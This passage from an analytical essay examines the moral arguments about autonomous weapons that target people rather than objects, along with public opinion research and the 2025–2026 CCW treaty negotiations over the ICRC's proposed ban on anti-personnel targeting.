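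However, Sparrow doubts the fourth step, because it treats the robot as the killer. Unless machines become moral agents, we might just as well see the robot as a tool an officer uses to kill. The relationship is then between the officer and the soldier, and it doesn't seem to require the officer to know who the soldier is. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows whom it will kill. Someone who lays a mine can't know who will step on it, because that hasn't been determined yet. Sparrow adds that this comparison may make people more uneasy about mines instead of less uneasy about robots. He also thinks that the more a weapon's supporters praise its ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to call it a mere tool. But he accepts that at least some of these weapons will have no agency.

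That leaves Sparrow with a weaker argument, based on what a killing expresses. Mutilating a dead enemy is a war crime, even though it causes him no suffering, because it shows contempt for him. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared social understandings. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and he cites a survey that found high hostility to the idea. He concedes that a case based on convention is much weaker than critics of these weapons would like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty.

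The argument from convention could imply different verdicts on the three killings. If most people were appalled by a machine that hunts men but untroubled by one that hunts tanks, only the first would express contempt. The line would then fall almost exactly where the ICRC wants it, but its position would depend on public feeling, and using such machines could stop being disrespectful once people got used to them. Sparrow's partial answer is that ideas of what counts as mutilating a corpse may change, but the duty to treat the dead with respect is much harder to revise.

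### Data points

In their 2019 article *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer urge campaigners to rely less on the principle of distinction and more on human dignity. They argue that better technology might eventually answer the objection that machines can't tell civilians from combatants. They add that this objection suggests there is nothing wrong with using the weapons on combatants, who have dignity too. They are wary of a treaty that merely restricts autonomous weapons to places without civilians, such as the high seas. Such a treaty would not protect a soldier in an empty desert.

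They argue that an autonomous weapon reduces the person it kills to a data point, because it has no conception of what taking a life means. In response to the objection that it makes no difference to a dead man what killed him, they say that a death nobody meaningfully decided on is arbitrary, and that this matters to the person dying. They think it matters even more to the society responsible, which may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms if no soldier has to live with having killed.

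The phrase "data point" fits the man on foot better than the man in the tank, because the weapon measures the first man's heat and outline but only the second man's tank. Perhaps the man in the tank therefore escapes the indignity of being reduced to a data point. It is at least as plausible that he suffers a worse indignity, since nothing in the process detects his presence.

Rosert and Sauer also make a broader claim, that humans should make every life-and-death decision on the battlefield. That covers the tank and apparently the radar too, because their best example of an existing lethal autonomous weapon is the Harpy, which attacks radars.

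Part of their case is tactical. Appeals to dignity provoke a strong reaction, and engineers can't refute them by building a better sensor. This may be good campaign advice, but being hard to refute doesn't make an argument sound. They also point out that dignity is no vaguer than proportionality, which lawyers use all the time. That is fair, although vagueness is more of a problem when the idea has to distinguish two killings as similar as these.

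### Targets with people inside

*The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) distinguishes two arguments about dignity that writers often treat as one. The first, originally put forward by Peter Asaro, is about the killer's duties. It holds that taking a life is arbitrary, and so unjustifiable, unless a human being has made a considered decision to do so, fully appreciating the value of that life. The second, from Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, is about the victim's rights. On this view, unlike a soldier facing a human enemy, who can at least hope for mercy, a soldier facing a machine has nobody to appeal to, because the decision to kill him was made "on the basis of hypotheticals", either by programmers or through the machine's own learning.

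Neither argument applies to a rocket in flight, a satellite or another robot. For targets like these, Amoroso and Tamburrini ask instead whether the weapon threatens international peace. They give the example of underwater drones that could trail submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The drones might kill nobody and still undermine nuclear deterrence. Where human lives are directly at stake, however, dignity takes priority over any good consequences. They apply this to existing weapons as follows:

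| Weapon | What it strikes | Human control they require |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome | Rockets in flight | Officers set the area beforehand, and nobody needs to approve each shot |
| Brimstone in search mode, Harpy | Armoured vehicles, radars | Someone judges the targets, area and time beforehand, and can still veto the strike |
| Border sentry guns | People | At least a veto, though they recommend that someone approve each shot |

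They therefore distinguish targets that have people in or near them from targets that don't. The sentry gun needs somewhat more control than the missile, but only for the practical reason that guarding a border usually leaves time for someone to approve a shot. The soldier in the desert would get some human attention whether he was on foot, in the tank or beside the radar.

This is the most consistent of the dignity positions, and it would limit what armies can do. A pilot could no longer fire a Brimstone and forget it if the missile needed a live link and an operator with time to object. It is also doubtful whether a veto gives Asaro what he asks for. An operator who lets a strike go ahead has seen a tank on a screen but not the man inside it, and she may not have thought about him.

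### What systematic killing does to people

In their 2023 article *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz ask how an autonomous weapon could be morally worse than a remotely piloted drone if both carry the same missile and do the same thing to a human body. They answer that the wrong lies in the process that selects the target. They call this process systematic killing and argue that it degrades both the people it targets and the people who carry it out.

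Killing people on a pre-set description degrades them by putting them in fixed categories that hide the differences between individuals. In the Boer War, British forces measured the success of their sweeps by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders wanted high body counts, and almost anyone in a conical hat or loose dark clothes could look like an enemy. An intelligence source said that, to an analyst in the American drone programme, the person being hunted became just a "selector".

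Renic and Schwarz explain the effect on the killers using the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued that authorisation from above, routine, and the dehumanisation of victims weaken people's normal inhibitions against violence. With autonomous weapons, the software's apparent superiority can take the place of an order from above, since operators who don't fully understand how it reached its answer have little choice but to trust it. Routine gives them fewer chances to ask whether they should be killing anyone.

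These are serious dangers, but most of the historical examples involve systems that killed the wrong people, or far too many people. The soldier in the desert, by contrast, is a lawful target whom the weapon has correctly identified. Renic and Schwarz hold that no machine should hunt human beings unless it can weigh everything that makes a particular person liable to attack. They say this problem is especially acute in cities and in counterterrorism, where the task is much more complex than recognising an enemy in uniform. Their argument is therefore weakest for a uniformed soldier in an empty desert.

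The remaining objection is that an army that gets used to launching weapons at uniformed men may later launch them at people whose status is less certain. That is a good reason to worry about those other people, but it doesn't show that the army has wronged the uniformed soldier it kills. The same worry applies to weapons aimed at tanks, perhaps with more force. When the US Army assessed its SADARM shells in Iraq, it counted vehicles, and a commander reading such a count can easily forget that vehicles have crews.

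### The case that nothing new is happening

Heller's 2023 article, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, rejects all arguments of this kind. He writes that people decide which kinds of person and object an autonomous weapon will strike, and that the weapon carries out their instructions and doesn't itself decide to kill anyone. He points out that even Sparrow admits this view is reasonable.

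The ICRC suggested in 2018 that someone who doesn't know which target a weapon will strike isn't really applying their intent to each attack. Heller replies that armed forces have fought this way for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, goes after any submarine within its range when a helicopter crew drops it on a sonar contact. The CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, fired a torpedo at any submarine that sounded Soviet. Troops sometimes shoot at places where they only suspect the enemy is hiding, to see whether anyone shoots back. To the objection that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points, Heller responds that the people under a B-52 at 25,000 feet are just as faceless to its crew, and so are soldiers in a tank that a Brimstone missile finds by its radar signature.

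He also finds arguments about the victim's experience unconvincing. A man about to die in an explosion can't know whether a person or a program selected him. If he did know, he might prefer the program, because it wouldn't hate him for his race or religion, and he wouldn't go through the anguish of pleading with someone who could show mercy but refuses. A precise machine might also kill him faster than a bayonet would.

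These comparisons are effective against anyone who objects to autonomous weapons but accepts bombing from a B-52. They don't show that either is acceptable. A critic could reply that high-altitude bombing also wrongs soldiers, but few would want to, because they would then have to condemn most modern warfare, including a good deal of self-defence.

The Brimstone comparison matters most here. Heller assumes that killing a tank crew on a pre-set description is acceptable, and infers that killing a man on foot this way must be too. That follows only if there is no morally important difference between the two killings, and defenders of the line between targeting objects and targeting people believe there is one.

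Heller also objects that a ban based on dignity would apply even if autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths. This affects how much the wrong to a soldier should count when governments write a rule for all wars, but not whether the soldier in the desert is wronged, because there are no civilians there.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply that critics need only believe that the machine takes over a role that used to depend on human judgement, not that it decides things as people do. They doubt that setting rules in advance, without knowing whom they will apply to, involves as much judgement as deciding to kill someone at the time. Soldiers who fire at a suspected position may know nothing about who is there, but they understand what a human target is and what it means to hit one, and they can take responsibility for doing so.

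Much of the reply concerns whether the technology works. For example, Schwarz and Renic trace the figure of nearly 95 per cent accuracy for PatScan, the doorway weapon detector, to a company's promotional video. That is a good reason to distrust the figure, but it has no bearing on whether the soldier in the desert is wronged, because the weapon identified that soldier correctly.

Their point about understanding helps him somewhat, but the commander who launches an autonomous weapon also understands what it means to kill a man. She isn't thinking of this particular man when he dies, but neither is a gunner shelling a map square. The gunner does make a new decision with every salvo, while the commander may make a single decision that covers a whole afternoon. This difference is important, but it is one of degree, and it shrinks if the weapon is active for only a minute.

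Schwarz and Renic also say that the Mark 46 and the CAPTOR aren't comparable to the weapons that worry critics most, which will use artificial intelligence and much broader targeting criteria. If so, narrow criteria make a weapon less troubling even when it drowns a submarine's whole crew. A narrow profile used in an empty desert should then also be less troubling, whether it describes a tank or a soldier.

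### Is the tank crew wronged as much?

Of these arguments, only Sparrow's appeal to convention distinguishes the man on foot from the man in the tank. If it is degrading to die because something matched a profile, both men have been degraded. Defenders of this distinction can say that the attacker doesn't intend the crew's deaths, that a crew can get away from the tank, or that the profile doesn't describe a human being. The table adds two cases to the original three to show where these answers fail.

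| Target | Would the attacker be content if the person survived? | Can the person get away from what the weapon is looking for? | What does the profile describe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man on foot, found by his shape and heat | No | No | A human body |
| Man on foot, found because he is firing | Perhaps, if he stopped for good | Yes, by not firing | Something he is doing |
| Man in a tank | Usually | In principle, but often not in time | A machine |
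| Soldiers in a troop carrier | Often not | In principle, but often not in time | A machine |
| Man beside a working radar | Usually | Yes, by switching it off or walking away | A signal |

Nagel's rule covers only what people do to each other intentionally, and a commander who wants a tank out of action usually doesn't mind if the crew escape. An attack aimed at a man on foot, however, fails if he escapes. This difference is real, but it depends on the commander's reasons, not on the weapon. An army that wanted to kill experienced tank crews could use the same target profile.

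It is also an odd way to defend anyone's dignity. People who excuse unintended deaths usually expect the attacker to have weighed them against the good the attack would do, but the law doesn't require this for an enemy crew. A soldier whose death nobody intended or weighed hasn't obviously been shown more respect than one whose enemy meant to kill him.

Heyns's complaint that the target is left without hope has less force when the weapon is aimed at an object, because the people using the object may be able to escape by leaving it or switching it off. A radar operator can simply switch off the set. A tank crew can climb out, but under a SMArt shell they may have only seconds of warning, if any. A person targeted directly has no object to leave, but some people on foot can still avoid attack. A soldier facing a weapon that strikes only people who are firing can save himself by holding his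 fire, which leaves him better off than the tank crew.

A better answer is that a profile for soldiers has to describe human beings as things to destroy, by their height, warmth and way of moving, whereas a profile for tanks describes a machine. Sparrow's comparison with vermin seems apt. There is also a practical worry that software that can find a soldier's body can find anyone's, so it could be used against a crowd of protesters, while software that finds tanks would be of little use for that.

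A weapon that searches for uniforms is still searching for people, even though Heller regards recognising a uniform as recognising an object. This view suggests that a profile for soldiers could describe equipment as well, but a uniform matters only because of the person wearing it. An empty tank is often worth attacking, unlike a uniform nobody is wearing.

This gives some reason to think that building machines to target people is worse than building machines to target tanks. But it gives the man on foot little complaint that the man in the tank couldn't also make. Both die because someone decided, perhaps hours earlier, to destroy whatever matched a description, and nobody considered either man individually.

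### Which side the soldier is on

The soldier in the example could be defending his country or invading someone else's. The law treats the two cases alike, but Eggert (2022) argues in *Handle With Care* that they differ morally. A Russian soldier who kills a Ukrainian soldier in battle acts within the law, but on her view he can still wrong the Ukrainian, because someone who is only resisting an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his moral right not to be killed.

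Eggert thinks the law is right to be this permissive with human soldiers. They often can't tell whether their cause is just, and it is hard to work that out on a battlefield. Some have been deceived or forced into fighting, and it would be unfair to forbid people who aren't to blame from defending their lives. These reasons don't apply to a robot, which can't be deceived or frightened and has no life to defend. She concludes that a machine's ability to follow existing law doesn't show that using the machine is morally permissible.

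She considers the obvious reply that robots are only weapons and that the people who deploy them may have all the usual excuses. She answers that reasons for leniency towards human soldiers don't automatically extend to machines. That isn't quite enough, because excuses don't apply to rifles either, and nobody thinks this matters. Her argument is more convincing when applied to the commander. An officer who launches a weapon from a safe headquarters has more time to think than an infantryman under fire and usually isn't acting in self-defence, but the same is true of an officer who orders an air strike.

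If Eggert is right, an unjust invader wrongs the soldier in the desert simply by killing him, whether he is on foot or in a tank. So her argument can't justify treating weapons aimed at people differently from weapons aimed at objects, even though her main concern is weapons that target people.

### What the public thinks

Sparrow's appeal to convention depends on how people feel about these killings. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. It covered six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, with varying amounts of human control. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support it, but this objection was much more weakly related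 to their views on the other uses. Overall, the best predictor of support for military AI was whether someone thought AI was beneficial.

This fits Sparrow's claim fairly well, but other research suggests that the hostility is less firm than his argument requires. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an American experiment from 2015. Support for autonomous weapons was 61 per cent when they were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when they were described as offensive and no more effective. Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) explains that if people had objected just as much after hearing about these benefits, that would have been especially strong evidence of public opposition. Instead, they objected less. Presumably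 far fewer people would change their minds about mutilating corpses if told that it kept their own troops safe.

People also seem to care a good deal about mistakes. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

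There is a little evidence on how people would feel as targets. In a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, also covered in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 60 per cent of respondents said they would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than by an autonomous one. That counts somewhat against Heller's suggestion that many people wouldn't care. But respondents may have preferred the remotely operated weapon only because they expected a human operator to make fewer mistakes or be more likely to spare them.

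None of these studies compares a weapon that targets people with one that targets objects, so they can't show whether the public makes the distinction that Sparrow's argument would need. An experiment could test this by telling one group that a weapon had found and killed three soldiers on foot, and another that it had found and destroyed a tank, killing the three soldiers inside. Both stories would need the same number of deaths, and respondents would have to know about the crew.

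## Attempts to write the line into policy and treaty

Governments and treaty conferences can require armed forces to treat people and objects differently without settling why the difference matters. Officials and diplomats have been trying to write such a rule for about twenty years. Their reasons have not always been moral, and an engineer made one early proposal so that armed robots would need fewer operators.

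### Canning's proposal

In 2006, Canning complained that every armed drone or robot was in effect "welded" to an operator, because a person had to release its weapons to prevent accidental killings. He argued that this made large numbers of these machines too expensive and too slow. He proposed letting them find and destroy enemy weapons by themselves, with an operator taking over by remote control when the target was a person, such as an enemy commander.

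His slides compare what the law allows with what he would leave to a machine.

| What is at the site | What the law allows | What Canning's machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and people that are both lawful targets | Target both | Target only the objects |
| Lawful objects, protected people | Target the objects | Target the objects |
| Protected objects, lawful people | Target the people | Hold fire |
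| No lawful target | Target nothing | Target nothing |

Canning said he was deliberately restricting the machine's targets, so its restraint towards people who are lawful targets is a policy choice. He quoted a US Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that in many situations an attacker could target either a person holding a gun or the gun itself, and "legally there's no difference". This counts against the view that the law of war already distinguishes between targeting people and targeting objects. It also helped Canning's case, because it meant a machine could lawfully destroy the gun even if the person holding it was likely to die.

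Canning hoped to avoid killing the person holding the weapon. His machine would warn the enemy that it was targeting the weapon, and might use a non-lethal device, such as a beam that heats the skin, to make him drop it. The enemy could then abandon the weapon and live, much as a radar crew targeted by a Harpy can switch off the radar.

The weapons that Canning cited as legal precedents gave nobody that choice. They included the CAPTOR mine and a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew a winding path over the sea until it found a ship. These are good precedents for machines that attack crewed vessels, but they don't support the idea of disarming people without killing them.

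He also pointed out that anti-personnel mines had provoked far more opposition than anti-tank mines. But he attributed this to anti-personnel mines staying lethal for decades, and anti-tank mines can last as long. So his explanation doesn't show that targeting people was the problem.

### Which weapons skip the Pentagon's senior review

The US Department of Defense adopted a similar line in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. It also lists kinds of weapon that need only the ordinary approval process.

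One exemption from senior review in the 2012 text covered human-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons could select and engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The exemption could therefore cover a new gun for shooting down missiles, but not one that picked out soldiers attacking a base.

In January 2023 the department rewrote the exemption to specify that such weapons may select "materiel targets", meaning equipment, and extended it to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The result is the same under both versions for a gun that selects soldiers as targets. The change might matter for a weapon like Canning's, because a rifle is materiel even when someone is holding it.

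Neither version bans anything. Senior officials may approve an autonomous weapon that targets people if they are satisfied with it, and the deputy secretary of defense may waive their review when the military need is urgent. Nor do all weapons aimed at objects escape it. A loitering munition that hunts for tanks needs the same senior approval as one that hunts for soldiers, because the exemption covers defence and not attack. (A separate exemption allows non-lethal measures such as jamming against equipment.)

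The directive is therefore weak evidence that the United States rejects anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but it does show that officials thought defensive weapons aimed at people needed closer scrutiny than those aimed at missiles. The record of air defences mostly supports that modest judgement.

### The ICRC's rule in the Geneva drafts

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons from targeting people, limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, and ban those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. Prospects for agreement did not look hopeless, as the ICRC (2022) cited an "increasing convergence of views among States" that successive chairs of the CCW talks had noted.

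Those talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, so any member state can block a text. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, working from a "rolling text" that he revised as governments commented. The table shows what happened to the limit on targets.

| Date | Text | What it says about targets |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | ICRC recommendation | No people, and only objects military by nature |
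| May 2025 | Chair's draft | "Military objectives by nature", according to the ICRC |
| December 2025 | Chair's draft | "Military objects" |
| July 2026 | Draft final report | No such restriction |
| August 2026 | ICRC's proposed additions | No people, and only "military objectives by nature" |
| September 2026 | Adopted report | Users should limit the types of target, with no ban on targeting people |

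The ICRC cites the May and December drafts of 2025 together as restricting the weapons to military objectives by nature. But in the December text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the phrase is "military objects". (LAWS, for "lethal autonomous weapon systems", is the term used in these talks.)

The difference could be large, because the law defines "military objective" but not "military object". The December phrase could mean the same as the ICRC's, or it could cover anything that is currently a military objective, including a requisitioned bus. A government that wanted to use autonomous weapons against such targets would have preferred the December wording.

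In another respect, the December wording was stricter than it looked. A weapon restricted to military objects could not target soldiers at all, because a person isn't an object. The ICRC's phrase is less clear on this point, since Dinstein counts individual soldiers as military objectives by nature. But nobody could have relied on the December clause as a ban, because it appeared in a list of measures that states "should" take and its stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians.

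A separate clause in the same draft called on states to limit the types of target, along with the area, the duration and the number of strikes. This clause is more flexible but restricts much less, because a user could meet the limit on target types by programming a weapon to attack only adult men.

Varella (2026) reports that Belgium warned at the March 2026 session against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". The draft final report that the chair circulated in July no longer included the restriction to military objects.

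### What the ICRC tried to put back

The ICRC responded in August with two additions, set out in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026):

- **Paragraph 35 bis** would prohibit states from developing and using autonomous weapons designed or used so as to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also cover any other weapon whose target profile "represents one or more persons".
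- **Paragraph 36(b) bis** would add, to the measures for keeping weapons under human control, "that the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature".

The language about presence, proximity and contact comes from the Mine Ban Convention. The reference to a target profile extends that language to weapons that recognise people at a distance, which drafters in 1997 had little reason to consider.

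The ICRC was careful not to make agreement depend on these additions. It called the draft without them a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, but warned that the missing ban and the deleted restriction significantly undermined it. This was a sensible tactic in a body that works by consensus, but it also made the additions easier to leave out.

On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, records his list of the main changes, which includes neither addition. He had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. Some delegations objected to the word "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Switzerland called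 what remained the minimum basis for moving forward.

The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text falls short of the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

The report does contain useful requirements. States are to operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit their targets, area and duration appropriately, and make it possible as far as feasible to stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news article. The article also records the ICRC's criticism that governments had mostly confirmed general principles of the law of war and had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. That criticism is accurate on the question of people and objects, because the report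 kept the limit on target types but has no rule that allows tanks as targets and excludes soldiers.

### November 2026: "elaborate", not "negotiate"

The CCW's member states then met in Geneva for a review conference, which they hold every five years or so. It endorsed the September report and had to decide what the experts should do next. The proposals were far apart:

- The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.
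- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft of a new protocol, which would bind the states that joined it, within a year.
- A proposal in the conference papers called for a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority supported this one early in the week.

Løvold describes how the majority then gave way in closed talks that ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The "protocol" became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions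 and restrictions.

The second deletion matters more for the line between people and objects. The ICRC proposes one prohibition and one restriction, and a government that wants them can no longer point to words in the mandate that call for such clauses. The mandate doesn't rule them out, however, because according to 日本時事新聞 the experts are to consider whether the law needs codifying and developing, as well as how existing law applies.

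Løvold, who plainly favors a treaty, treats the result as a defeat. 日本時事新聞 describes it as a small step forward, and the earlier mandate gives that view some support. An official United Nations record shows that the experts' task since 2023 had been to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. Now they are to write the instrument itself. They will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when they are also to recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

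Still, a recommendation needs consensus too, so the governments that resisted a binding text in November can do so again in 2028. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. By contrast, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee decides by majority, and on 29 October it called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

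Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines after the CCW had agreed only to restrict them. They could then include a ban on targeting people even if Russia or the United States objected. The treaty would not bind either country, which was also the weakness of the mine ban.

### Who wants a ban on targeting people, and why

By September 2026, more than 70 states had backed the draft elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Those elements contained no ban on targeting people, so backing them doesn't necessarily mean supporting one. A government could sincerely want a treaty and be content for it to regulate weapons that target people rather than ban them.

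The ban's most prominent supporters are outside governments. In a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans (Associated Press, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, 2026). They singled out unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly (Al-Monitor, 2026), but did not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. In July, Guterres had called it "morally repugnant" for a machine to select a target and take a life without human control.

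That moral statement is broader than the ban, since a machine that selects a tank may also take a life. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, calls on states to urgently revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems, but the principle in its title is also broader than the ban. The principle supports the ban without explaining why it should cover only anti-personnel systems.

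The ICRC's August paper gives reasons that fit the line better. It cites the danger to civilians and to soldiers who are out of the fight, and adds two reasons that don't depend on how a weapon performs in battle.

Police and security forces might use anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Human rights law generally allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine firing at a human shape is very unlikely to meet that standard. This is a strong reason to treat human targets differently from tanks. A CCW protocol would apply only to armed conflict, but a ban on developing the weapons would also help keep them from the police.

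The other is that such weapons could spread to armed groups, criminals and terrorists. The ICRC raises this risk, but its proposed wording doesn't fully address it. Paragraph 35 bis covers developing and using the weapons but not stockpiling or transferring them, both of which the Mine Ban Convention prohibits. A treaty meant to stop proliferation should probably cover sales.

Stop Killer Robots also argues that engineers can reduce bias in these systems but not eliminate it, and that a ban on targeting people would remove the possibility of biased automated killing. This is persuasive for profiles that use age, sex or clothing, as some American drone strikes did. But banning such profiles would not entirely remove the problem. A profile for pickup trucks would mostly affect whoever drives them, so the restriction to objects military by nature is needed as well. Acheson (2026) reports in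 *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that, in January 2026, some of the observers consulted by the chair also asked for an explicit ban on systems that target people.

The governments on the other side have mostly argued against new binding rules in general. Their reasons would count against this ban too:

| Government | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Nobody has shown that new legal limits are necessary, and autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. States can update a non-binding document as technology changes, and apply it without waiting for ratification. |
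| Russia | There are no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. Existing law applies, and each state should choose its own form of human control. |
| Türkiye | The experts' work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one. |

The Russian position comes from *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. The Turkish position comes from a United Nations transcript of the experts' last day.

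The American point about civilians deserves the most attention, because a ban could lead to more civilian deaths if a machine that selects soldiers would shoot fewer civilians than frightened infantrymen do. But Trabucco and Heller concede that nobody has systematically compared the two. The American claim is much better supported for missile defence, which the ICRC's clauses would still allow. The American case for flexibility is also weaker for a rule against targeting people than for other rules. Such a rule is meant to hold however good the software gets, whereas technical standards for testing software may well need updating every few years.

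Supporters of a ban can point to precedents in which governments agreed to give up a weapon before it spread. The ICRC (2026) cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned certain exploding bullets, and the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. But armies could fight much as before without these weapons. Ukraine and Russia already rely heavily on drones against infantry, so this ban would probably restrict how armies fight more than the earlier ones did.

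### Trying the wording on a tank and a rifle

Suppose states adopted both of the ICRC's clauses as written, and an army then fired a SMArt shell, whose submunitions search for armoured vehicles, at an enemy tank with three soldiers inside.

The shell passes. Its profile describes the heat and outline of a vehicle, and an empty tank would set it off just as well, so the presence of people isn't the trigger. A tank is also military by nature. The crew's deaths make no difference under either clause, even if the commander's main aim was to kill them. The August wording leaves much less room to argue about intentions than the word "directly" did, because it ties both the design and the use to what sets the weapon off.

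Attaching the rule to the trigger has an odd effect on troop carriers. If an army programs a weapon to strike a carrier only after its camera has detected soldiers climbing in, the presence of people is part of the trigger, so the ban would seem to apply. If the army removes this check, the weapon becomes lawful under paragraph 35 bis, even though it now strikes any carrier of that type, whether full, empty or abandoned. A weapon that holds fire when it detects someone with raised hands causes no difficulty, because it detects people in order to spare them and nobody could sensibly say that they trigger it.

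The rifle is harder. Suppose a drone searches for military rifles and dives on any that it finds, and that a soldier is carrying one. The manufacturer could make three points in its defence:

1. A rifle lying on a table would trigger the drone too, so a person's presence isn't the trigger.
2. The profile represents a rifle, not a person.
3. A soldier's rifle is military equipment, so it is military by nature.

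Read literally, the clauses might permit this weapon, although it would kill nearly everyone it struck. The word "otherwise" offers some protection, since a court could hold that a profile represents a person if it picks out things that people carry. That is surely the better reading in this case, because few armies would use a drone to destroy a rifle that nobody was holding. In practice, the rifle is only a way of finding the soldier. The manufacturer's last point would also fail for a farmer's rifle, and the drone's camera can't establish who owns it.

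Many drones would fail for a simpler reason. To reduce false alarms, engineers would probably have the software look for a rifle together with the arms and body of the person holding it, as in Sparrow's example of a heat source beside a radar reflection from a gun. Such a profile plainly represents an armed person. The literal reading helps only a manufacturer that excludes, or claims to exclude, the human body from the software entirely.

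Drafters could close the gap by adding that a profile represents a person if it describes something a person is wearing, holding or carrying. This would cover uniforms as well as rifles, which would answer Heller's point that a uniform is an object. Tanks, radars and mortars on the ground would still be permitted targets. Canning would have objected that the addition stops his machine from shooting at a gun in someone's hands, though an operator could still fire at it by remote control.

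The ban's definition of the weapons it covers offers another way round it. The September report characterises them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). But it excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target, or a "specific group of targets", and the timing. On 4 September the chair recorded governments' understanding that such a group must be one the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation, and not a general class of targets from which the weapon selects.

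The exclusion makes sense for the Brimstones that British jets fired at a known concentration of armoured vehicles in Libya, but it could equally apply to an attack on a platoon. If an officer sees 30 soldiers in a wood and sends a swarm of drones to attack them at once, she has arguably chosen a specific group and the moment of attack. The drones would then fall outside the definition, so paragraph 35 bis would not apply, even though software selects which soldier each drone hits and the drones cannot detect that a soldier has just put up his hands.
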